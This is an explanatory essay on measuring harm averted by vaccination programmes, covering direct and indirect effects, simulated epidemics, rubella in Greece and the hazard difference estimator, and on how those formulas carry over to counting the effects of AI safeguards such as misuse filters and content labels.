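Suppose again that the disease would die out before killing anyone if the town raised its coverage from 70% to 90%. The direct count of avertible deaths is 2,000 × 8% = 160, but the true number is all 440 deaths that occurred. The same three groups account for the difference. This time the extra dose comes first in the calculation, at the old coverage, and the change in coverage comes second:

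total avertible = N(α₂ − α₁) × [R₀(α₁) − R₁(α₁)] + Nα₂ × [R₁(α₁) − R₁(α₂)] + N(1 − α₂) × [R₀(α₁) − R₀(α₂)]

For the town, that is 160 + 180 + 100 = 440. The 180 is the gain to the 9,000 people with a vaccine, whose risk falls from 2% to zero as the disease disappears. The 100 is the gain to the 1,000 people who still have none.

Two indirect effects now matter, one on vaccinated people and one on unvaccinated people. If neither is negative, the direct count is a minimum. If one is negative, the direct count is still a minimum only if the other is large enough to offset it. The claim about avertible deaths can therefore fail in more ways than the claim about averted deaths, and a study can be right about one and wrong about the other.

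### Five simulated epidemics

We can't work out from the algebra when an indirect effect turns negative, so Jia and colleagues simulated epidemics. Their model sorts people into susceptible, infectious, recovered and dead, and follows vaccinated and unvaccinated people separately. As in Ross's equation, an unvaccinated person's rate of infection is proportional to the share of people who are infectious. The rate is that share times β, the number of effective contacts an infectious person makes per day. A vaccinated person's rate is θ times the unvaccinated rate, where θ is below one. Infectious people recover or die at the rate γ. A share μ of unvaccinated cases die, and a smaller share, κ × μ, of vaccinated cases die. Everyone mixes with everyone else, infected people are equally contagious with or without the vaccine, and survivors cannot catch the disease again. All vaccination takes place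 before the outbreak, and recipients are chosen at random.

Real epidemics are more complicated than this model, but Jia and colleagues wanted a counterexample. If the claim fails in the simplest model, nobody can take it for granted in a realistic one. They compared 70% vaccination coverage with none to test averted outcomes, and 90% with 70% to test avertible ones.

| Scenario | Is the direct count a minimum for averted outcomes? | Is it a minimum for avertible outcomes? |
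|---|---|---|
| Constant conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Contacts (β) rise from 0.15 to 0.6 per day on day 300 | No | No |
| Fatality (μ) rises from 1% to 10% on day 300 | Yes for infections, no for deaths | Yes for infections, no for deaths |
| Efficacy wanes from day 100 and reaches zero on day 300 | Yes | No |
| Efficacy wanes and contacts rise | No | No |

Under constant conditions, the claim also provably holds at the end of the outbreak for any two levels of coverage. In simulations with many other combinations of parameters, no exceptions appeared at earlier dates.

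Under stable conditions, the claim about averted outcomes holds because vaccinating some people cannot leave unvaccinated people worse off. Over a whole epidemic, an unvaccinated person's accumulated exposure is Λ = (β/γ) × Z, where Z is the share of the population that ever catches the disease. (This ignores the slight effect of deaths on population size.) That person's chance of infection is 1 − e^(−Λ). Without a vaccine, everybody has this chance, so Z = 1 − e^(−Λ). With a vaccine, some people have a lower chance, so the same exposure produces fewer infections. Fewer infections then reduce exposure, and the epidemic ends with a lower Λ.

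The argument depends on β/γ staying constant, so that a late infection exposes other people no more than an early one does. The claim about averted outcomes still holds if vaccine efficacy wanes, because the argument does not depend on the vaccine continuing to work.

Scutt and colleagues show how much benefit a direct count can miss in such conditions. They modelled a population of 500,000 in which 2% of people are infected at the start, 2% of unvaccinated cases are fatal and the basic reproduction number is 1.2. Vaccinating 100,000 people averts about 2,200 deaths, about 1,600 of them among the unvaccinated. The other 600 are deaths that the vaccinated would have suffered if there were no vaccine, so a direct count at actual coverage would be even smaller. But the model keeps the reproduction number constant during an epidemic, and Scutt and colleagues say they did not examine what would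 happen if it changed.

### Escaping infection early and meeting a worse epidemic later

People whom a programme spares from an early wave remain susceptible. If conditions later get worse, they face the disease then, whereas without vaccines most people would already have had it.

A second invented town of 10,000 shows how this can make the claim false. The example uses the contact rates from the table. As in Jia and colleagues' later simulations, the vaccine cuts the rate of infection by 90% and the infectious period is about 14 days. At 0.15 contacts a day, each case would infect 2.1 others in a fully susceptible town, and without a vaccine about 83% of people catch the virus in the first wave. At 70% coverage, each case infects only 0.8 others. If ten people bring the virus to town, it dies out after a few dozen infections. By day 300 the programme has averted about 8,300 infections,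 and a direct count would include fewer than 100 of them.

Then contacts rise to 0.6 a day and a traveller brings the virus back. Without the programme, most people are already immune, so the second wave is small and the share who have ever caught the virus rises only from 83% to 92.3%. With the programme, hardly anyone has immunity from infection, and the virus spreads fast enough to cause a large outbreak despite the vaccine. It infects 99.2% of the unvaccinated and 38.5% of the vaccinated.

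By then, about 9,230 people have caught the virus without the programme and 5,670 with it, so the total averted is 3,560. The direct count is 7,000 × (99.2% − 38.5%), or about 4,250, so it exceeds the total by 690 and is not a safe minimum. The excess equals the population of 10,000 multiplied by the 6.9 percentage points that the programme added to unvaccinated people's risk. The programme was still well worth having because it prevented more than a third of all infections.

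Conditions have to change a good deal before the direct count exceeds the total. In the example, contacts must rise by a factor of about 2.3 for this to happen by the end of the second wave. Jia and colleagues quadrupled contacts and fixed the date of the change in advance, although in reality contacts and fatality often respond to the epidemic itself. Their simulations show that the direct count can exceed the total, but not how often it does so in real programmes.

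The paper lists ordinary reasons for a rise in contacts, such as colder weather, a more contagious strain or the end of restrictions. In the simulations, contacts rise on the same day with and without vaccines. But if people go out more *because* of the vaccine, contacts rise only in the scenario with the vaccination programme. The indirect effect is then smaller than in a model that holds behaviour fixed, and it could turn negative even if the disease does not get worse.

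A rising fatality rate has a similar effect, but only on the count of deaths. Suppose that without a programme, 80% of unvaccinated people catch the disease, all at a time when 1% of cases are fatal. The risk of death for unvaccinated people is then 0.8%. With the programme, their risk of infection halves to 40%, but half of those infections come after the fatality rate has risen to 10%. Their risk of death becomes 20% × 1% + 20% × 10% = 2.2%, almost three times what it was without the programme.

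Influenza did become more severe between the spring and autumn of 1918. But Jia and colleagues describe two ways delay can also help. If doctors learn to treat a disease better, people who catch it later are more likely to survive. If hospitals run short of beds at the peak of an epidemic, spreading the cases out saves lives. In both situations, the direct count misses even more of the benefit than it would under constant conditions.

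When vaccine efficacy wanes, only the claim about avertible outcomes fails, probably again because vaccination delays infections. At 90% coverage, the programme can delay the epidemic until the vaccine has worn off, and the disease then spreads as though hardly anyone had been vaccinated. At 70%, more of the epidemic happens while the vaccine still works, and the people infected then become immune. Higher coverage can therefore lead to more infections and deaths than lower coverage. In that case, a direct count of avertible deaths would show a benefit from extra vaccination even though it would have increased total deaths.

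### Rubella in Greece

A rubella vaccination programme in Greece appears to have had a harmful indirect effect of this kind. Rubella is usually mild, but infection in the first three or four months of pregnancy can cause miscarriage, stillbirth or congenital rubella syndrome, a group of serious birth defects. *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece* (Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam, 1999) reconstructs what happened from published studies, official records and hospital data.

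Around 1975, Greek doctors began giving one-year-old boys and girls a vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The country had no policy for reaching high coverage and did little to protect adolescent girls and young women. Coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s. That seems to have been enough to slow rubella but not to stop it, so more girls grew up with neither the vaccine nor a childhood infection. In Athens, the share of pregnant women who could still catch rubella rose from 12% in 1971–75 to 36% in 1990–91.

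A major epidemic followed in 1993. The average age of patients was 17, whereas a study from the early 1960s had put the average age at infection at 8.5. Doctors reported fewer cases than in the 1983 epidemic, but the disease was more common among people aged 15 or over. Investigators confirmed congenital rubella in 25 babies, or 24.6 per 100,000 live births, and knew of seven who had died during the twelve-month investigation. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues think it was probably the country's largest epidemic of the syndrome since 1950.

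People caught rubella at a more dangerous age, so congenital rubella could increase without the virus itself becoming more dangerous. If this account is right, the programme's total effect in 1993 was to increase congenital rubella. A direct count would have missed this because it compares vaccinated with unvaccinated women in the same epidemic, and the vaccinated women were safer.

The evidence is better for the direction of the effect than for its size. Greece had no surveillance system for congenital rubella, and hospitals probably missed many cases after earlier epidemics, so the low numbers recorded before 1993 are unreliable. But Panagiotopoulos and colleagues argue that an earlier epidemic as large as the one in 1993 is unlikely to have gone unmentioned. The shift towards older patients appeared in every health service they studied, and earlier modelling had indicated that congenital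 rubella could increase in the long run if uptake stayed below 50–60%. Still, there was no comparable population without the vaccine, so nobody can say how many of the 25 cases would have occurred anyway.

Some countries instead vaccinated adolescent girls, which protects the girls themselves but has little effect on how the virus circulates. For that policy, the direct count would nearly equal the total. The Greek programme vaccinated small children, which was meant to keep the virus away from pregnant women. Because it relied on this indirect protection, a count that ignores indirect effects was least suitable for judging it.

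### What remains of the direct count

Jia and colleagues did not at first regard the direct count as a meaningful causal quantity on its own, so it was useful in that paper only as a possible minimum for the total. The simulations made even that use doubtful.

In their later paper, Jia and colleagues defend a narrower use of the direct count. Researchers who cannot measure the total can still estimate how much vaccinated people gained from their own doses. They can do this with a trial in one population that randomly assigns people to different vaccination dates or to no vaccine. For each date, they multiply the number of people assigned to it by the difference between their risk over the whole trial and that of people who never got the vaccine. The sum is an unbiased estimate of the direct count, even when people infect one another. However, people in national registries were not randomly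 assigned to vaccination, and those who choose to get vaccinated may also be more careful in other ways. Jia and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

Jia and colleagues recommend estimating the total with a transmission model, although this requires more assumptions. They advise against calling a direct count a minimum without first examining the sign of the indirect effects. For averted outcomes, this means finding out whether the programme made unvaccinated people safer, which is easier than finding out how much safer. The 67% fall in meningococcal C disease among unvaccinated young people in Britain is an example of useful evidence. But the evidence has to cover the same period as the count, because the sign can change. In the town with two waves, the indirect effect was strongly positive on day 300 but negative by the end of the second wave.

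## What do "protected", "unprotected" and "coverage" mean for an AI safeguard?

A vaccine directly protects the person who takes it, but many AI safeguards act on one person to protect another. If a chatbot refuses to help write a scam email, the refusal applies to the scammer but protects whoever would have received the email. Anyone using the vaccine formulas for a safeguard therefore needs to decide first who counts as protected, which harm to count and what coverage is a share of. No study seems to have applied these formulas to an AI safeguard, so the translation below is an inference from the formulas and from evidence in other fields.

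### Three arrangements

| Arrangement | Unit | Outcome | Coverage is a share of | How the uncovered could be affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is the person protected (responses to self-harm, limits for minors) | A user | Harm to that user | Users | Friends pass on safer or riskier habits |
| The user is the possible offender (fraud, intrusion, sexual deepfakes) | A possible offender | Offences that person commits | Possible offenders, or their accounts or requests | Other offenders take over the victims, or learn workarounds |
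| The measure marks content for an audience (AI labels) | One post seen by one viewer | The post misleads the viewer | AI-made posts | Viewers trust unlabelled posts more, or less |

The vaccine terms fit best when the user is the person the safeguard is meant to protect. R₁ is then the risk among people whose chatbot has the safeguard, and R₀ is the risk among people whose chatbot lacks it. But a covered user may get no protection. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how well people notice attacks that reach them through AI agents, found that only 24% of users noticed the first security disclaimer. Even if the disclaimer removed all risk for everyone who noticed it, the average risk among covered users would fall by only about 24%.

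It is safer to define protection by what the service does than by whether the user notices the disclaimer, even though the effect then looks smaller. Users in the same study who spotted attacks had trusted AI less from the start, so people who notice a disclaimer may well be more careful anyway. Comparing them with everyone else would attribute the effect of their caution to the disclaimer.

When the user is the possible offender, the direct count depends on whether the analyst measures outcomes for victims or for offenders. An analyst who measures outcomes for victims would compare people whose own chatbot has a fraud filter with people whose chatbot has none. Both groups receive the same scam emails, so the direct effect is zero however many scams the filter stops. The filter works like a vaccine that does nothing for the people who take it but stops them from infecting others. If the analyst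 measures outcomes for offenders instead, the direct count includes every fraud that the filter stopped a covered offender from committing, which is why the table uses the offender as the unit.

Nobody has a register of possible offenders, so analysts would probably have to count accounts or requests. But the number of blocked requests is a poor guide to the number of crimes prevented. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of harmful requests, and each of 100 fraudsters rewords a request until one succeeds, making up to five attempts. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, 67 of the fraudsters eventually succeed, so the filter blocks about 270 requests but stops only 33 people.

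Some of those 33 may commit the fraud without the chatbot. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers measure "harmful capability uplift", the advantage a determined user gains from a model beyond what existing documents, search engines and software provide. If answering a request gives no uplift, refusing it prevents no harm. The crimes are also hard to count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, say that scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

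With labels, the same viewer sees both protected and unprotected posts, often within a minute. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which unlabelled items gained credibility when only some items carried a warning. Labelling every AI-made image would bring coverage to 100% but would not remove this problem, because misleading photographs taken by people would still carry no label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found that labels made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with such photographs. An analyst who left posts with those photographs out of the population would miss a harm that the labels caused.

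The choice of outcome also matters, because an AI label tells viewers how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-made images. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measured how far messages about public policy moved the opinions of 1,601 Americans, and found no significant difference between labelled and unlabelled messages. The same kind of label could therefore have a positive direct count for false beliefs and a count near zero for persuasion.

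### The same data from three different pasts

Suppose a safeguard covers 600,000 people in a population of a million. In one year, 1 in 1,000 of the covered people and 3 in 1,000 of the uncovered people are harmed. That makes 600 cases among the covered and 1,200 among the uncovered, for a total of 1,800. The risk difference is 2 per 1,000, so the directly averted harm is 600,000 × 2/1,000 = 1,200 cases.

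The total depends on the rate that everybody would have faced without the safeguard, and nobody observed that rate. The table shows the total for three possible values of it.

| Rate without the safeguard | Cases without it | Averted among the covered | Averted among the uncovered | Total averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 2,200 |
| 2 per 1,000 | 2,000 | 600 | −400 | 200 |
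| 1.5 per 1,000 | 1,500 | 300 | −600 | −300 |

The observed data are identical in all three rows, which differ only in the rate that would have occurred at zero coverage. A larger sample would give more precise estimates of the 1 and the 3, but it would not help to choose between the rows. If the rate at zero coverage would have been exactly 3, the safeguard left uncovered people's risk unchanged, and the direct count equals the total. If it would have been 1.8, the safeguard averted nothing on balance.

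In the last row, the safeguard causes 300 extra cases, yet covered people are still better off than they would have been without it. Each of them would be unwise to give it up, because an uncovered person now faces three times the risk of a covered one. A survey of satisfied users would find no problem. A company could also truthfully announce that its safeguard cuts the risk of harm by two-thirds. That figure is correct in every row, but it compares covered and uncovered people after the safeguard has already affected both groups.

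### Where changes in behaviour belong

People who feel safer may take more risks, which is called risk compensation. Suppose the covered people would have had a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 had they stayed as careful as before. The direct count would then have been 1,500 instead of 1,200. The 1,200 already reflects that loss of 300, because the direct effect compares the risks people actually face. An analyst who subtracted risk compensation from the 1,200 would count it twice.

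Riskier conduct among *uncovered* people is part of the indirect effect. They might take less care because they have heard that chatbots are now safe and don't realise that theirs has no safeguard. This also inflates the direct count. Suppose their rate of harm rises from 2 to 3 per 1,000, while the covered rate stays at 1. The gap between the groups doubles, and so does the direct count, from 600 to 1,200. The safeguard appears more useful, although the only change is that 400 more uncovered people were harmed.

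*Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour* (Gonçalves, Olliaro and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show how much risk compensation can matter. Vaccination raises the share of people with many social contacts from 30% to 70%. Among the vaccinated, 21% of people with many contacts and 14% of those with few fall ill. Among the unvaccinated, the figures are 35% and 25%. The average risk is 18.9% with the vaccine (0.7 × 21% + 0.3 × 14%) and 28% without it, so the vaccine is 32.5% effective. If vaccinated people had kept their old habits, their risk would have been 16.1% and the vaccine would have been 42.5% effective.

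Gonçalves and colleagues call the version with unchanged habits a natural direct effect. Here "direct" means that the effect excludes anything caused by changes in the person's own behaviour, whereas in the vaccine counts it means that everybody else's coverage stays fixed. In this example, the count would use a risk difference of 9.1 points, while the natural direct effect is 11.9 points. Someone deciding whether to introduce a safeguard needs the 9.1 figure, because real users will react to the safeguard. The 11.9 figure can help someone decide, for example, whether to spend money on persuading users to stay careful.

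Ordinary vaccine trials may not give the first figure either. Participants do not know whether they received the vaccine or a placebo, so knowing that they are vaccinated cannot change their behaviour. Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski (2023), in *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination*, describe a trial that would separate the two effects. One lottery decides whether a person gets the vaccine, and another decides what the researchers tell them they received. Researchers have run such trials with caffeine, nicotine and alcohol, but Stensrud and colleagues know of none with a vaccine, where telling unvaccinated people that they are protected would be unethical. An unblinded trial avoids this deception, but it measures the immunological and behavioural effects together, as *Using NonTargeted HPV Infections in Studies with Risk Compensation* (2026) explains.

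An AI company that quietly switches on a filter for a random half of its users is running something close to a blinded trial. If it later advertises the filter, users may respond in ways the test did not capture, so the test result could be too favourable. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, which found that risk compensation occurs in some settings and not in others, depending on how visible the safety measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour and how much control they have over the situation. By these criteria, a silent filter should cause little risk compensation. Parental controls are more likely to cause it, since parents choose them, trust them and can respond by supervising less.

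There is a little evidence from chatbots, and it is mixed. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that uses a separate AI model to check each chatbot reply and flag problems such as flattery or invented facts. The extension recorded the chats of 45 frequent users for one week without showing flags and for another week with flags. Weeks later, 27 of the 45 said they were more cautious or less trusting when they used chatbots without the tool. But the average ratings for all five checking habits surveyed, such as verifying important information elsewhere, were lower for the week with flags. Some users also took the absence of a flag as reassurance, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged".

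Risk compensation would produce lower ratings like these, but they are weak evidence for it. Only one of the five drops remained significant after correction for multiple tests, the two surveys asked about different periods, and there was no control group. The later caution, if it is real, also makes the vaccine terms harder to apply, because people who have switched the tool off are no longer covered but still benefit from it. They therefore do not belong in the same group as people who never had it.

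Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that researchers who have no data on behaviour can sometimes detect a change in it by looking at infections the vaccine does not target. If vaccinated people catch more of these than comparable unvaccinated people, the vaccinated people have probably been taking more risks. An analyst could try the same with a safeguard against self-harm by checking whether its users act on bad financial advice more often than people without it. The check would work only if the safeguard had no effect on financial advice and the two groups were otherwise alike.

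### Freezing what other people do

A safeguard can also change what third parties do, and a count must either include or exclude their response. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, offer a precise way to describe this choice. They define the harm of an action by comparing how well off a person is with how well off they would have been under a default action, such as no treatment. Cases where the person ends up better off count as benefit and do not cancel the harm.

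They illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Each leaves 80% of patients alive. The first cures 60% and does nothing to the rest, so it makes nobody worse off. The second cures 80% and kills 20%, and half of those it kills would have survived untreated. Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points, but the second's gain is 40 points of benefit minus 10 of harm. Total averted harm is also a net figure. In the middle row of the million-person table, the 200 averted cases are 600 fewer cases among the covered minus 400 more among the uncovered.

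Some cases need a further definition, which Richens and colleagues call path-specific harm. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs even if Alice had done nothing, so by the simple comparison she did him no harm. The path-specific comparison changes Alice's action but keeps Eve's as it actually was, which was to do nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft harmed him.

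Suppose a filter stops Alice from defrauding Bob, but Eve, who uses a model without a filter, defrauds him instead. Without the filter, Alice would have defrauded Bob and Eve would have left him alone. There is one fraud either way, so the filter averted none in total. If we instead hold Eve's actual behavior fixed, she defrauds Bob with or without the filter, and Alice would also have defrauded him without it, so the filter averted one fraud. The direct count is also one, because it includes only frauds by covered offenders, and Eve is not covered.

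The right comparison depends on the question. Alice's theft wronged Bob whatever Eve was planning, so it makes sense to hold Eve's behavior fixed when deciding who deserves blame. But a police force forecasting the number of frauds next year has to account for how she would respond.

### The assumptions behind the formulas

The formulas for total averted harm assume an idealised trial, and AI safeguards make each of the trial's assumptions hard to meet. The trial needs separate groups that do not affect one another. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) explains that causal inference is typically impossible without some such structure, because researchers see the outcomes of only one way of assigning the treatment. *Estimating the total treatment effect in randomized experiments with unknown network structure* adds that the approach does not work when people are highly connected across groups.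 Distance can separate groups when the harm is an infection, but it does little to separate them when the harm is online fraud.

An AI system can also spread a treatment's effects between people who never meet. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video platform whose recommender learns from all its users together. If treated users watch different videos, the recommender may start suggesting those videos to untreated users. Only 10% of users were treated, which limits the problem but does not eliminate it. Similarly, a misuse filter that learns from blocked requests in one country and then runs everywhere could partly treat the untreated group. A comparison between the groups would then understate the filter's effect.

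The formulas also assume that there is one version of the treatment. Vaccine researchers already have trouble with this when a programme takes months, and Jia and colleagues define a separate direct effect for each vaccination date. A company may update a filter many times a year, and even one version can be a different treatment for different users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the public release of an AI model with safeguards that skilled users can remove but that may still deter opportunists. In the model, these safeguards are worth having if the misuse they deter outweighs the trouble they cause for people using the AI for defence and any other lost benefits. In the direct count, the effect among covered people is therefore an average over opportunists whom the safeguard stops and experts who can remove it.

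Random assignment is the assumption that most obviously fails. People choose their AI services, and a fraudster has a good reason to choose one without a filter. Suppose the filter does nothing and nobody's behaviour changes, but offenders are three times as common on the unfiltered service as on the filtered one. The rates would be 1 and 3 per 1,000, as in the example, and the calculation would still give 1,200 averted frauds. Vaccine studies have a milder form of this problem, because careful people are more likely to get vaccinated.

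In the example, the same million people use AI with and without the safeguard, but real populations of users change. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, after a rapid and uneven rise. An analyst can easily allow for growth that would have happened anyway, but a safeguard may itself attract users. Suppose that without the safeguard the rate was still 2 cases per 1,000 users, but only 700,000 people would have used AI because many parents would have kept their children away. There would have been 1,400 cases instead of 2,000. With 1,800 cases observed, the total effect changes from 200 cases averted to 400 caused. An analyst can avoid the error of assuming a fixed number of users by counting everyone in the population, whether or not they use AI, but must then also count the harm that non-users suffer in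 other ways.

Finally, the vaccine formulas don't account for opponents who study the safeguard and look for ways around it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which examines safeguards in scientific publishing, warns that sophisticated participants may adapt to a control while ordinary users still face false alarms and the burden of compliance. Vaccinated people normally become safer as more people get vaccinated, but adaptation can reverse this effect for an AI safeguard. As more services adopt the same filter, a workaround becomes more valuable, so more people will look for one, and the filter may protect each covered service less. A risk difference measured when few services used the filter would then be too high once most of them did.

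### When a safeguard could raise the risk to uncovered people

As with vaccines, the direct count is a safe minimum only if the safeguard leaves uncovered people no worse off on average. Jia and colleagues identify causes of a negative indirect effect, most of which have possible counterparts in AI. These counterparts are inferences that nobody has tested on a real safeguard.

In the simulated epidemics, delay caused the harm because people who escaped an early wave met a worse one without immunity. AI capability is growing too. According to Bengio and colleagues, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew during 2025 from those that take a programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. If harm per incident grows with capability, a later incident will be worse than an earlier one. That alone would not make the indirect effect negative, because capability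 grows with or without the safeguard. People must also gain something like immunity from early harm, and lack it if a safeguard postpones that harm.

Fraud might work this way. Suppose that without safeguards, most people would meet a clumsy AI scam this year, lose $100 and become suspicious of the next one. With safeguards on the main services, the scam reaches them two years later, in a form so convincing that they lose $2,000. Uncovered people would then be worse off because of the safeguard. But banks and police could use those two years to improve their defences. Whether delay helps depends on how quickly the scams and the defences improve, and on how much people learn from being cheated. Without evidence on how much they learn, the case that delay is harmful seems weak.

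Safeguards may also weaken over time as workarounds spread. In the simulations, waning protection alone never made directly averted harm exceed total averted harm, but that result may not hold for AI. A workaround developed against a strong filter may also defeat the weaker filters of other services, whereas a vaccine that wears off does not make the virus more dangerous to the unvaccinated.

The rubella epidemic in Greece suggests that a measure could also move harm to a more vulnerable group. An age limit might keep younger teenagers off the services that check ages and leave them with smaller ones that have no protections for anybody. It might also delay their first use of a chatbot until their parents no longer supervise them. Both effects are speculation, but an average over all ages could hide either one.

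The most plausible causes of a negative indirect effect do not require a delay. Offenders can switch to unprotected victims or services, and viewers can put more trust in unlabeled posts. The switching of offenders has no close counterpart in the vaccine models, where an infection that fails to take hold in one person does not move on to someone else instead.

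## What goes wrong when the unprotected comparison group changes?

A direct count uses unprotected people to estimate what would have happened to protected people without protection. This works only while the two groups stay comparable. If unprotected people drop out of the comparison after being harmed, or if high-risk people move into the unprotected group, the count can be several times too high. This can happen even when the protective measure has no effect on people it does not cover.

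### Counting while a rollout is still going on

The formulas so far assume that all vaccination happens before the outbreak. Real programmes take months, and a person vaccinated in June was an unvaccinated person in May. The trial that Jia and colleagues propose for gradual rollouts deals with this by keeping people grouped by the vaccination date that a lottery assigned them. Let ρₖ be the share of the N people assigned to date k, Yₖ the share of that group who have had the outcome by the end, and Y_never the same share among people who never get the vaccine. The estimand is then

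directly averted = N × Σₖ ρₖ × (Y_never − Yₖ).

Most published studies calculate something else. For each day or week of the epidemic, research groups in Israel, Chile, Brazil and Japan calculated the hazard among the vaccinated and among those not yet vaccinated. The hazard is the share of people still unaffected at the start of the period who have the outcome before it ends. The groups subtracted the hazard among the vaccinated from the hazard among those not yet vaccinated, multiplied the difference by the number of vaccinated people still unaffected, and added up the results for all periods. Jia and colleagues call this the hazard difference estimator.

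They compare the two calculations in an imaginary trial with six people.

| Group | People | Fall ill on days 0–59 | Fall ill on days 60–119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated on day 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vaccinated on day 60 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Never vaccinated | 2 | 1 | 1 |

By the end, everyone in the never-vaccinated group has fallen ill, compared with nobody in the first group and half of the second. The estimand is therefore 2 × (1 − 0) + 2 × (1 − ½) = 3 cases.

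In the first 60 days, two of the four people not yet vaccinated fall ill, so their hazard is ½. Two people are vaccinated, so the hazard difference method counts 2 × ½ = 1 case averted. After day 60, three vaccinated people and one unvaccinated person are still well. The unvaccinated person then falls ill, so the hazard is 1 and the method adds 3 × 1 = 3 cases, for a total of 4.

The extra case comes from the two people vaccinated on day 0. The method counts one averted case among them in the first period and two in the second, for a total of three, although each person could have fallen ill only once. Without the vaccine, one of the two would on average have been ill by day 60 and could not have fallen ill again.

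The same thing happens on a larger scale whenever a vaccine works. As unvaccinated people are infected, fewer of them can still catch the disease, which epidemiologists call depletion of susceptibles. The vaccinated group keeps more of its susceptible members. The method multiplies the unvaccinated hazard by the number who remain, as if all of them would have stayed uninfected until then without a vaccine. If the vaccine has no effect, both groups lose susceptible members at the same rate and the error disappears.

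Correcting the calculation requires no new observations in a trial. Jia and colleagues show that researchers can take the *number* of new cases among people not yet vaccinated, scale it to the original size of the vaccinated group, and subtract the cases among the vaccinated. In the six-person trial, the first period has two cases in a group of four, equivalent to one in a group of two. The second period has one case in a group that began with two people, equivalent to two in a group of four, so the two scaled counts add up to 3.

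### When depletion matters

To see how large the error can get, Jia and colleagues simulated a population of 300,000 in which 20% of people get the vaccine on day 0, 30% get it on day 60 and half never do. The first three rows below use a vaccine that cuts the rate of infection by 90% and a disease that kills 10% of those infected. The next three use published values for real diseases. In the last row, the disease and vaccine are the same as in the third, but 1% of the population gets vaccinated each week for 99 weeks. (The reproduction numbers are for a fully susceptible population.)

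| Simulation | Reproduction number | Infections overcounted by | Deaths overcounted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | 2.1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Medium spread | 2.9 | 14% | 0.7% |
| Fast spread | 3.6 | 50% | 2% |
| COVID-19, original strain | 2.1 | 2% | 0.0% |
| Seasonal flu | 2.0 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Measles | 18 | 47% | 0.0% |
| Fast spread, weekly rollout | 3.6 | 204% | 5% |

In the fast-spreading epidemic, the vaccine directly averts about 57,000 infections, but the hazard difference method estimates 85,000. With the weekly rollout, the method gives about three times the true number. The reproduction number only roughly predicts the error. In the model, flu and COVID-19 have similar reproduction numbers, but a case of flu lasts about five days and a case of COVID-19 about fourteen. Flu therefore goes through more rounds of infection by day 60, which probably explains why the method's error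 is larger for flu.

The estimate for deaths is nearly right because people who catch the disease and recover stay in the group at risk of death. The death rate among unvaccinated people therefore already reflects that many of them are now immune. Only the dead leave the group, and they are few unless the disease is extremely deadly. When Jia and colleagues set the fatality rate at 100%, the method overcounted deaths by 29% to 61%.

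The Japanese count of 18,622 deaths directly averted in 2021 should be almost free of this error. The count of 2.6 million infections directly averted in Tokyo is more doubtful, because about a third of the city's population caught the virus in five months. The true direct share there may be lower than 30%.

Researchers with only a national registry have a further problem, since nobody assigned the vaccination dates. Some people who would have been vaccinated in March died in February, so the share vaccinated in March can't be used as the share destined for vaccination then. Jia and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of people newly vaccinated in a given period by the share of unvaccinated people who survived long enough to be vaccinated. In a simulated registry, this recovers the right share (30%) and the right number of averted deaths (562, compared with 563 from the hazard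 difference method). But it assumes that vaccinated and unvaccinated people were otherwise alike. Jia and colleagues note that people who have already had the infection are less likely to get the vaccine. Their immunity would make the unvaccinated group look safer and lower the count of averted deaths.

The method can also underestimate avertible deaths, which are those that vaccinating everybody on day 0 would have prevented. In simulations of a vaccine that prevented infection but did not make infections less deadly, the estimate was about 20% too low at fatality rates of 1% and 10%, but 8% too high when every infection was fatal. The method leaves out part of what people vaccinated on day 60 would have gained from an earlier dose. Correcting this requires data broken down by vaccination date, which public registries often do not provide.

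A company that switches on an AI safeguard in stages could make the same mistake. Suppose it gives a scam filter to a random half of its users and records each user's *first* loss to a scam. Of the users who have not yet lost money, 10% of the unprotected and 1% of the protected lose some each month. After a year, 72% of unprotected users and 11% of protected users have lost money, so the filter has averted about 604 first losses per 1,000 protected users. The hazard difference method gives 1,023, which is more than one first loss per user.

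With rates a tenth as high, the method gives 107 instead of 102. Most serious harms from AI are probably rarer still, so depletion alone should seldom distort a count much. A company can also avoid the problem by keeping users in the data after their first loss and counting every loss, but this fails if users who lose money close their accounts.

### People who leave because of the safeguard

Depletion removes people from the comparison after the harm has happened. People can also switch groups before any harm happens, as some do when a service adds restrictions. The error is then large even if the harm is rare.

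Suppose a million people use two chatbot services. Of these, 900,000 are ordinary users, who suffer harm at a rate of 1 per 1,000 a year without a safeguard and 0.5 per 1,000 with one. The other 100,000 are high-risk users, with a rate of 9 per 1,000. At first, neither service has a safeguard. Service A has 600,000 ordinary users and all the high-risk users, and service B has the other 300,000 ordinary users. Each year, ordinary users suffer 900 cases of harm and high-risk users suffer another 900, for a total of 1,800.

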